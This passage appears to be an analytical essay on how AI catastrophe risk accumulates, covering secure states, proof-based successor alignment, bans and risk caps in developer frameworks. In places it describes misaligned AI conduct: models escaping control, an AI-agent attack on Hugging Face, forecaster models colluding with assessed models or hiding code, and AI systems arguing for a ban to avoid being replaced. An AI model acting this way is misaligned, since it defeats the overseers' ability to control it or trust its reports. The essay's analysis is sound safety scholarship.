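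In the simulation, people have decades to become richer and adjust their policy, but the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent risk within 18 months would leave almost no time for this. AI could make people richer much faster. If potential consumption grew by 30 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the hazard in the model would eventually fall by 6 percent a year. But it would first rise by 30 percent a year, and governments would have to tighten their policies just as quickly.

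The economist Andrew Leigh, a minister in the Australian government, considers these obstacles in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh uses "extinction" to mean the loss of the whole species, which is narrower than catastrophe as defined here. He argues that societies spend too little on survival because:

- future generations cannot vote or pay for their own protection;
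- each country benefits from other countries' precautions and hopes that they will pay;
- companies profit from new capabilities, while rivals share the benefits of safety work;
- nobody can measure the risk well, so governments may underestimate it;
- a disaster that never happens wins politicians little credit.

Most of these are reasons to expect actual policy to fall short of the planner's policy in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Leigh concludes from their work that the effect of growth on survival depends on which technologies grow and how people govern them. In his account, AI becomes more dangerous when capabilities such as autonomy and cyberattack skills grow much faster than defences such as alignment research, testing and monitoring. He wants governments to assess how every frontier technology affects the hazard rate as well as productivity. He also proposes treating monitoring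 systems, safety institutions and international agreements as "survival capital" that countries build up like roads or factories.

Leigh's approach is more useful for AI policy than hoping that growth will bring safety. A government can't rely on wealth to lower the risk if the companies that create the wealth also decide how much to spend on safety, but it can support defences directly or restrict a dangerous capability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mechanism also depends on such measures, since growth lowers the risk in their model partly by leading people to accept severe regulation sooner.

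Self-interest alone could justify far more spending. Leigh cites a calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which, under some assumptions, spending 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even if people give no weight to future generations. Jones's main estimate, also giving them no weight, is above 8 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly 0.0001 percent of its output. They think this greatly understates the true effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work on smaller disasters. Even if the true figure were a hundred times as high, it would be about 0.01 percent.

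## What could keep the risk low permanently?

Growing wealth might lower the hazard over centuries, but only while people keep choosing safety over consumption. A more durable solution would be a *secure state*, a lasting condition in which the remaining hazard is so small that the cumulative risk stays low over the whole future. The four main candidates are aligned AI systems that align their successors, institutions that AI keeps stable, a permanent ban on more capable AI, and a scientific limit that nobody can get past.

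### AI systems that align their successors

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a chain in which each AI system creates a more capable one. It calls this recursive self-improvement even when humans still do almost all the work. If the first powerful system were aligned and every system passed its goals on unchanged, people would have to solve alignment only once.

Such a chain has to be extremely reliable. If each handover has the one-in-a-thousand risk of corrupted goals assumed earlier for self-upgrades, the chance that 1,000 handovers all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Keeping the total risk to 10 percent over those 1,000 handovers would require a failure rate of at most about one in 9,500 per handover. For an AI that made a billion small changes to itself, the same limit would require a failure rate of about one in 9.5 billion per change.

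The risk at each handover might fall over time, because each system may be better at alignment research than the one before. If the first handover carries a risk of one in a thousand and each later risk is 1 percent smaller than the last, the total risk over an endless chain of handovers is just under 10 percent. But each system also has to align a more capable successor than its predecessor did, so the risk at each handover could rise instead.

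Testing can't establish reliability this high. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one change in 9.5 billion is fatal, a developer would need about 28 billion tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble future changes, even though every change alters the system being tested.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, turned to mathematical proof for this reason. They study "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They aim to avoid a separate chance of catastrophe at each self-modification, but not to reach absolute certainty, since a proof is only as strong as its axioms. If there is a 1 percent chance that the axioms are wrong about the system, the total risk stays at 1 percent whether the system makes ten proved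 changes or a billion.

Relying on proof has its own difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Löbian obstacle. It arises when an agent that acts only if it can prove the action is safe tries to build a successor that follows the same rule.

1. The agent can't foresee everything a more capable successor will do. It knows only that the successor will prove each action safe before taking it.
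2. To approve the successor, the agent must therefore show that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.
3. If both reason from the same axioms, the agent has to show that its own proofs can be trusted in general.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, rules this out. A consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

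The agent could still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for some simple agents. They left open how agents that reason with probabilities should decide whether to modify themselves. They concede that their agents are very far from a realistic AI, but compare the work to knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. They argue that this knowledge is a long way from building the chess computer Deep Blue, but that someone without it would have had no hope of building Deep Blue.

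Later work has made some progress on the probabilistic case. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, which the Löbian obstacle doesn't affect. They assume, among other things, that the agent knows what its future self will judge best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that if this knowledge is slightly wrong, the same error appears in the result, so the agent may prefer to change itself by up to that margin. Only an agent whose errors shrink to zero as it learns would recover the full guarantee.

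In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin makes the more practical suggestion that every change a program makes to itself should carry a proof. People could then prove that the program keeps some property however often it rewrites itself. For AI, the property is hard to state. A programmer can define exactly what it means for a program never to alter a certain file, but nobody has a comparable definition of never disempowering humanity.

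Statistics offers another way to limit the total risk across repeated modifications. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 measured how well aligned an AI is, with 0 meaning irreversible catastrophe, and each modification might raise or lower the score but never lowered it on average. Because the score can't exceed 1, the chance that it is above 0 at any later time is at least its expected value. An AI that started at 0.95 would then have at least a 95 percent chance of never failing, over any number of modifications. But nobody knows how to measure such a score, so the argument mostly restates what a safe chain of modifications would have to achieve.

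The AI also has to judge the future by its current goals. In a formal model of reinforcement learning, the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges them by the goals it has now. An agent that judged them by its future goals could give itself goals that are easy to satisfy.

### Institutions that AI keeps stable

Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and disagree about what the founders meant. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could largely remove these causes. It would let an institution store complex values in digital form, use error correction to preserve them accurately for very long periods, and keep copies in many places to protect against larger losses. They conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt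 such an institution.

The claim about storage is easy to believe. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance per year of flipping. A single copy of a petabyte of data, or 8 quadrillion bits, would develop about 8 billion errors a year. With seven copies and a yearly majority vote on every bit, the expected number of errors in a billion years is about 280. With nine copies, the chance of even one error over the same billion years is about 0.1 percent.

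This assumes that something keeps replacing worn-out hardware and that no single cause destroys every copy at once. A billion-year archive therefore needs active caretakers and can be no more secure than they are.

Preserving a description of some goals also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Whatever goals today's models have are mixed up with everything else in their weights, not kept in a separate file that could be protected while the rest of the system learned, so further learning could change them. An institution could get around this by storing a complete copy of a trusted AI and restarting it from time to time to judge whether newer systems had strayed from its goals. But the old copy might be no better than people at understanding a much more capable system.

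Intelligent action is the greater threat. A single aligned AI or a stable institution would need enough power to stop anyone else from building a misaligned system.

Mistakes in a stable institution's goals would be very harmful, because error correction preserves bad goals as faithfully as good ones. It could preserve a dictator's ambitions or a moral error that most people now share. If the goals belonged to a misaligned AI, the stable institution would itself be the catastrophe.

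Deciding how soon to establish such an institution is therefore difficult. Suppose that establishing it now carries a 20 percent chance of preserving bad goals, and that ten years of further thought would cut this to 10 percent. Waiting would then raise the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 86 percent if the hazard in the meantime is 0.5 percent a year, but lower it to 74 percent if the hazard is 2 percent a year.

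### A lasting ban

A ban would prevent new generations of AI rather than make them safe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stress that it would have to be stable for thousands of years. The narrowest ban they consider would allow present systems and forbid stronger ones, though the line between them would be fuzzy. A broader ban would forbid all machine learning, and the most extreme would forbid artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages. A treaty could enforce the ban, as with chemical weapons, or a strong taboo could, as with human cloning. Monitoring the specialized chips that large models need would also help.

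A ceiling on capability removes only the step risk, which comes from moving to more capable models. The state risk would remain, because people would go on running the models below the ceiling. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the risk of catastrophe over 1,000 years would be 63 percent even if nobody broke the rules. Either the ceiling would have to be low enough to make the state risk negligible, or safety research would have to continue. If research halved the hazard every 20 years, the total risk over all time would be less than 3 percent.

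Competition between developers and widespread doubt about the danger make it hard to agree on a ban. Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways these obstacles might be overcome. Humanity might decide after long debate that the technology is too dangerous, as it turned against slavery. AI systems might themselves argue for a ban to avoid being replaced by improved versions. Accidents might also convince people of the danger.

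The accident would have to be large enough to change many minds, but one large enough to guarantee a ban is much less likely to happen and might leave nobody to impose it. It would also have to be clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to blame on some detail that engineers could correct. The Hugging Face break-in was clearly an AI system's fault, but it may be too easy to blame on such a detail, since developers have partly blamed the 2026 incidents on poor operational security.

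Accidents have changed the course of technologies before. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island injured nobody but made it much harder to build nuclear power plants in the United States. Yet cars kill more than a million people a year and have not been banned.

This leads Cappelen and colleagues to consider how safety research could backfire. They imagine a safety measure that stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts development, and a later system that can get past the measure destroys humanity. They want some researchers to work on turning accidents or near misses into support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Near misses are preferable because they can provide a warning without deaths, but people who see that the safeguards worked may feel reassured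 instead.

Even a successful ban might not last. Cappelen and colleagues point out that none of their examples has shaped a technology for a thousand years. A ban with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting that long. To have an even chance, its yearly chance of collapsing would have to be below 0.07 percent.

A collapse of the ban wouldn't necessarily lead to catastrophe, since governments might restore it in time. If the ban broke down once every 200 years on average, and each breakdown carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe before the ban returned, the total risk over 1,000 years would be 39 percent. Better computers and algorithms would make each breakdown more dangerous, unless the ban also covered progress in those. A ban therefore looks more promising as a way to gain time for another solution than as a permanent one.

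### A scientific limit

A technical plateau would need no enforcement, because nobody would know how to build a dangerous system. It would count as a secure state only if it came before anyone could build AI systems able to destroy humanity themselves or help terrorists do so.

One argument for a plateau in AI capabilities is that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep increasing. It combines abilities such as learning, reasoning and creativity, and improving each one may not produce general superintelligence. But Bostrom observes that a machine that thought like a human but a trillion times faster would be superintelligent in an obvious sense. The danger also doesn't depend on superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that millions of human-level AI systems in charge of much of the economy and of weapons could be enough for a catastrophe.

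They also report two technical reasons for expecting a plateau: larger language models might never learn to plan, and developers might run out of human-written text to train them on. Both reasons now look weak, since hundreds of agents coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face and capabilities have kept rising. Even if progress did stall, Cappelen and colleagues note that such obstacles are more relevant to the next few decades than to millennia.

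A stall would also be hard to recognize as permanent. Under the uniform prior, a stall that had lasted 50 years would have only about a 5 percent chance of lasting another thousand years. A theoretical explanation of why stronger systems are impossible would be far better evidence than the length of the stall, but nobody has one. People can't create a plateau by choice either, so a plan for keeping the risk low can't depend on one.

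### Is permanent control impossible?

Some writers think that no arrangement could keep powerful AI safe indefinitely. Yampolskiy has dismissed the idea as a "perpetual safety machine". *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues at length that the control problem has no solution, and that people can build "safer AI" but never AI that is 100 percent safe. He regards partial safety as no safety at all when humanity's existence is at stake.

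Showing that perfect safety is impossible doesn't show that catastrophe is certain, because hazards that never reach zero can still have a finite sum.

The paper focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy correctly reasons that a solution to this case would also cover the easier ones. But even if nobody can control such a system, people might still control one that stops improving, or one that accepts only changes it can check. Yampolskiy grants that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, and leaves the cases in between for later work.

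Mathematicians have proved some limits on program verification, but these concern arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. A developer doesn't need such an algorithm, because it can choose which program to run. It can use a checker that outputs either "safe" or "don't know" and reject every program that isn't marked "safe". The checker will turn away some safe programs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. Programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs in this way, even though the general problem is unsolvable.

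The theorem doesn't settle whether anyone can do the same for advanced AI. Developers don't write a neural network's weights line by line with a proof in mind, and the property they care about concerns the whole world as well as the program. These are good reasons to expect great difficulty, but they don't prove that it's impossible.

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning against concluding too quickly that safe AI is impossible. That claim covers every design anyone could ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a mathematical proof that something can't be done from the feeling "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy answers that nobody has proved the control problem solvable either, and that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in a solution. Both points are fair, and they leave open whether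 the control problem can be solved.

A related argument concerns a machine that runs itself and keeps changing because it never stops learning. According to the argument, only a tiny fraction of the ways it could change are safe for humans, so given enough time it will end up on an unsafe path. Safety would then require perpetual control, which resembles perpetual motion.

Saying "given enough time" assumes that the hazards have an infinite sum, which is what the argument needs to show. The probability of making a safe change also isn't the share of possible changes that are safe. Most random edits to a program would break it, but engineers don't edit at random. Perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy, but no known physical law requires a minimum risk per year. The same reasoning would apply to humanity, which never stops learning either.

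A better argument for this view is based on natural selection. Machines that maintain and copy themselves will tend to spread, whatever their designers intended. Conditions that suit them, such as the extreme heat of a chip factory's furnaces, are often deadly to people. Even if most machines protected humans, a minority that did not could gradually take over the resources people need. Selection would keep favoring machines that exploit any weakness in the safeguards, which is a reason to expect the hazard to stay above some floor.

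In *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, one participant replies that an aligned AI could design a very robust successor, with enough error correction to keep its copies practically free of corruption until the end of the universe. Another answers that this attributes a "magical quality" to error correction. The criticism is sound insofar as error correction can confirm that a file matches the original, but not that following the file's instructions will still have good effects in a changed world.

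Exact copying would still weaken selection, because selection acts on differences between copies. Powerful AI systems would also have reason to prevent uncontrolled competition, since most of them would lose. They might police each other far more effectively than people could. But humans would be safe only if those systems also protected people, and kept doing so long after people could no longer force them to.

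## What do limits on risk per release or per month allow in total?

Until someone establishes a secure state, governments and companies can only limit how much risk they accept. Most limits apply to one model or one month at a time, so developers can obey every limit while the total risk keeps growing.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal safety group judges whether the safeguards for each proposed deployment "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a broader category than catastrophe. The group's list of factors to consider doesn't include the risk that earlier deployments have already added. If "sufficiently" meant a chance of catastrophe below 0.5 percent per release, the total could reach 9.5 percent after 20 releases and 39 percent after 100, even if every release met the limit.

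### One percent per company per month

The AI Futures Project gives an example cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Three companies at the cap would produce a combined hazard of 0.03 a month. Over 30 months (18 at full speed plus a year's delay), the cumulative hazard would be 0.9, and the probability of catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 59 percent. With six companies at the cap, it would be 83 percent, even if the six were formed by splitting each of the original three in two.

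Three companies at the cap would reach the 40 percent total on which the Project based its figure in 17 months. If the cap slows development to 30 months, each company's monthly risk would have to average 0.57 percent to keep the total at 40 percent. The Project would set the maximum above 1 percent because it expects the early months to be safer than the later ones.

The 59 percent is the most the cap allows, and developers could take far less risk than that. Gan's version of the cap, 1.6 percent per company per month, would allow a total of 77 percent over 30 months, slightly more than the 75 percent in the scenario without any cap. Under one policy that obeys Gan's cap, developers spend a year using all their computing power for safety research and then follow their usual path a year late. The total risk is then only 8 percent, even if safety research is about 30 percent less productive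 than Gan assumes, because the hazard reaches the cap only at the very end. A monthly cap limits the risk in any one month, but the total depends on how long developers stay close to the cap.

### The comparison with aviation

The AI Futures Project points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit. If the aviation limit applied to each of three AI companies for every hour of the 30 months, it would allow a total risk of about one in 15,000.

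Even the aviation limit would allow one disaster every ten years on average, at 100 million flight hours a year. The limit would need to be much stricter for a disaster that nobody could recover from.

The Project calls its own threshold "enormously high". It accepts so much risk because it bases the threshold on what the United States could achieve alone if China did not regulate AI adequately. It would consider lowering the threshold if China adopted similar rules and raising it if China sped up. It also thinks even 1 percent could be extremely hard to achieve while AI is changing so fast. Companies might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for catching a model trying to gain unmonitored access to their data center.

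These are reasons to doubt that a lower risk is achievable, but they don't make a risk of 1 percent a month acceptable. They also depend on the risk being very high without a cap. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk of full-speed development were 10 percent over 18 months, the average hazard would be only 0.2 percent per company per month, and a 1 percent cap would have no effect for most of that time.

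### Budgets and tightening caps

A regulator could instead fix the total risk and divide it among releases. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105, so 50 releases could each carry a risk of about 0.21 percent, but a fifty-first could carry none. To allow for an unlimited number of releases, the regulator could let each one use at most a tenth of the remaining budget. The first release could then carry a risk of about 1 percent, but the fiftieth only 0.006 percent, although it would probably be far more capable.

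A cap that tightens over time can also keep the total finite. The table assumes three companies that always take as much risk as the rule allows.

| Limit | After 30 months | After ten years | Over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent per company per month | 59 percent | 97 percent | certain |
| 0.1 percent per company per month | 9 percent | 30 percent | certain |
| 1 percent per company per month at first, halving every year | 36 percent | 41 percent | 41 percent |
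| Total budget of 10 percent | at most 10 percent | at most 10 percent | at most 10 percent |

The tightening cap would be hardest to meet late in development, when the AI Futures Project expects the danger to be greatest. A budget would have to cover models in use as well as new releases. Companies would have a reason to use up a shared budget before their rivals did, unless the regulator gave each company a fixed share, as governments do with pollution permits.

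The hardest part of keeping to a risk budget might be refusing to renew it. Once people have survived the first 10 percent risk, another 10 percent looks no worse than the first did. But if they renewed the budget every year, the total risk would reach 65 percent in ten years.

### Forecasts as a tripwire

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a limit on forecast harm instead. A government agency or outside body would run several AI forecasters with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the chance of specified disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current plans went ahead. A high enough forecast would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause. Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a set period.

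A 12-month risk forecast would let regulators act before a dangerous capability appeared in tests. It could also include the risk from planned research, which tests of a finished model don't measure. But it would miss the risk from a model likely to behave well for two years and then cause a catastrophe.

Abaluck doesn't set a threshold, but says that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would require immediate action. Any fixed threshold allows risk to accumulate, because each new forecast leaves out the risk already taken. A yearly risk just under 10 percent would add up to more than 50 percent over seven years.

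How forecasters combine different dangers also matters. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks, but adding them would be safer. If five different disasters each had a 1 percent chance, the headline figure would be 1 percent, although the chance of at least one disaster could be almost 5 percent.

### Marginal risk

Many developers also assess a model's *marginal risk*, which is how much it adds to the danger that already exists. Marginal risk depends on the baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline when it measures how much its models help people make biological or chemical weapons. Because this baseline is fixed, the measured risk grows as models become more dangerous. If the baseline is instead the most dangerous model currently available, each release can raise the baseline for the next.

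For example, a rule might allow each release to be at most 10 percent riskier than the one before. If the first model has a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe and every later release uses the full allowance, the fiftieth carries a risk of almost 11 percent, and the chance of at least one catastrophe across all 50 is about 70 percent. If each release had to stay at the original 0.1 percent, that chance would be about 5 percent. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that small increases can add up in this way and finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use.

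Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, explicitly or implicitly. The wording differs:

- **OpenAI** may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.
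- **Anthropic** may argue that its risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- **Google DeepMind**, in its September 2025 framework, may adjust security levels if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security.
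- **Meta**, in its February 2025 framework, counts a model as critical only if a disaster "would not occur without this particular model".

There is a reasonable case for such tests. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model, expensive safeguards on a second model may protect nobody. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warns that a fixed standard could handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards. Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure than total risk.

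The argument is strongest when two models offer the same help to the same person. Even then, Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about the riskier model, may find it hard to switch, or may do more damage by combining the two. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each misaligned model could escape by itself. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent.

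Marginal risks can also be small when the total is very large. The post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's share should naively be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter offers a counterexample in which three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence and a 10 percent chance of aligning it well enough, and the first to build it determines the outcome for everyone. The total risk is 89 percent, and it would still be 86 percent if one developer quit.

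The commenter's arithmetic is right, but it is a strong argument against relying on marginal risk. Each developer could truthfully claim to add only 3 percentage points, and these contributions sum to 9, not 89. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a worker has jobs at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could claim that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

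Comparisons with existing systems can make an industry safer when they set a minimum standard, as in the European transport regulation principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. AI developers' clauses instead let them weaken their safeguards because another developer's are worse. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival keeps standards from falling indefinitely, but the least careful developer still determines how far they can fall.

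Developers would also have to judge a rival's model correctly, while knowing much less about it than about their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet established whether that model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections.

### What the laws count

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly address risk model by model. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet both, the company may deploy a model if its remaining risk is acceptable, and doesn't deploy a riskier model without further safeguards. This procedure doesn't limit the total risk from many acceptable models or from several companies.

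The framework also defines severe harm partly by a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far below catastrophe, but it is poorly suited to gradual disempowerment, since people could lose control without any single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't cap their combined risk either.

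Williams and colleagues find that the EU code appears to let developers compare a model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft. It is less clear whether they may do so for other safety measures.

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to measuring total risk. Every three to six months, they assess all the company's publicly deployed models together, along with some internal ones. Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is small. But the policy sets no numerical limit, and the reports rate risk in words rather than probabilities.

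### Who would estimate the hazard?

MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* invites companies that consider the chance of catastrophe acceptably low to quantify that belief so that others can criticize it. The AI Futures Project would have several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate that chance. The regulator would then average their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

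Gan points out that a regulator can enforce most other limits by observing how companies use computing power, but a risk cap requires someone to assess the hazard itself. Assessors would first have to agree on what they are estimating. The AI Futures Project notes that a takeover could count as irreversible when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data center, or only after a billion people have died. The second definition is clearer, but by the time it is met, governments might have lost the power to intervene.

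AI forecasters could update their estimates quickly, but their accuracy for this purpose is unproven. Abaluck finds that in forecasting tests the best language models now do about as well as the median member of the public, but worse than superforecasters. Inside information might improve their forecasts. Abaluck would test this on events that happen more often, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security failures, and would add superforecasters' estimates until the models catch up.

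Good results on common events would not show that the estimates for catastrophe are right. Even if the risk stayed constant, showing with 95 percent confidence that it was below 1 percent per company per month would take about 300 company-months without a catastrophe. With three companies, that is more than eight years, far longer than the period the cap is meant to cover.

Assessment errors also do more harm under a cap than their average size suggests, because the models that pass are disproportionately those whose risk the assessors underestimated. If assessors are equally likely to halve or double the true risk, half of all models with a 2 percent monthly risk would appear to meet a 1 percent cap.

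Companies would have strong reasons to influence the estimates, and the AI Futures Project expects them to press assessors for lower figures. It also warns that a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked, since bias would be hard to prove. Abaluck adds that companies or their models might hide information from AI forecasters, or that the forecasters might collude with the models they assess. Collusion would be harder if the forecasters came from different developers and companies didn't know which ones were used. Abaluck proposes heavy penalties for companies that conceal information, but doubts that anyone could entirely prevent models from hiding code.
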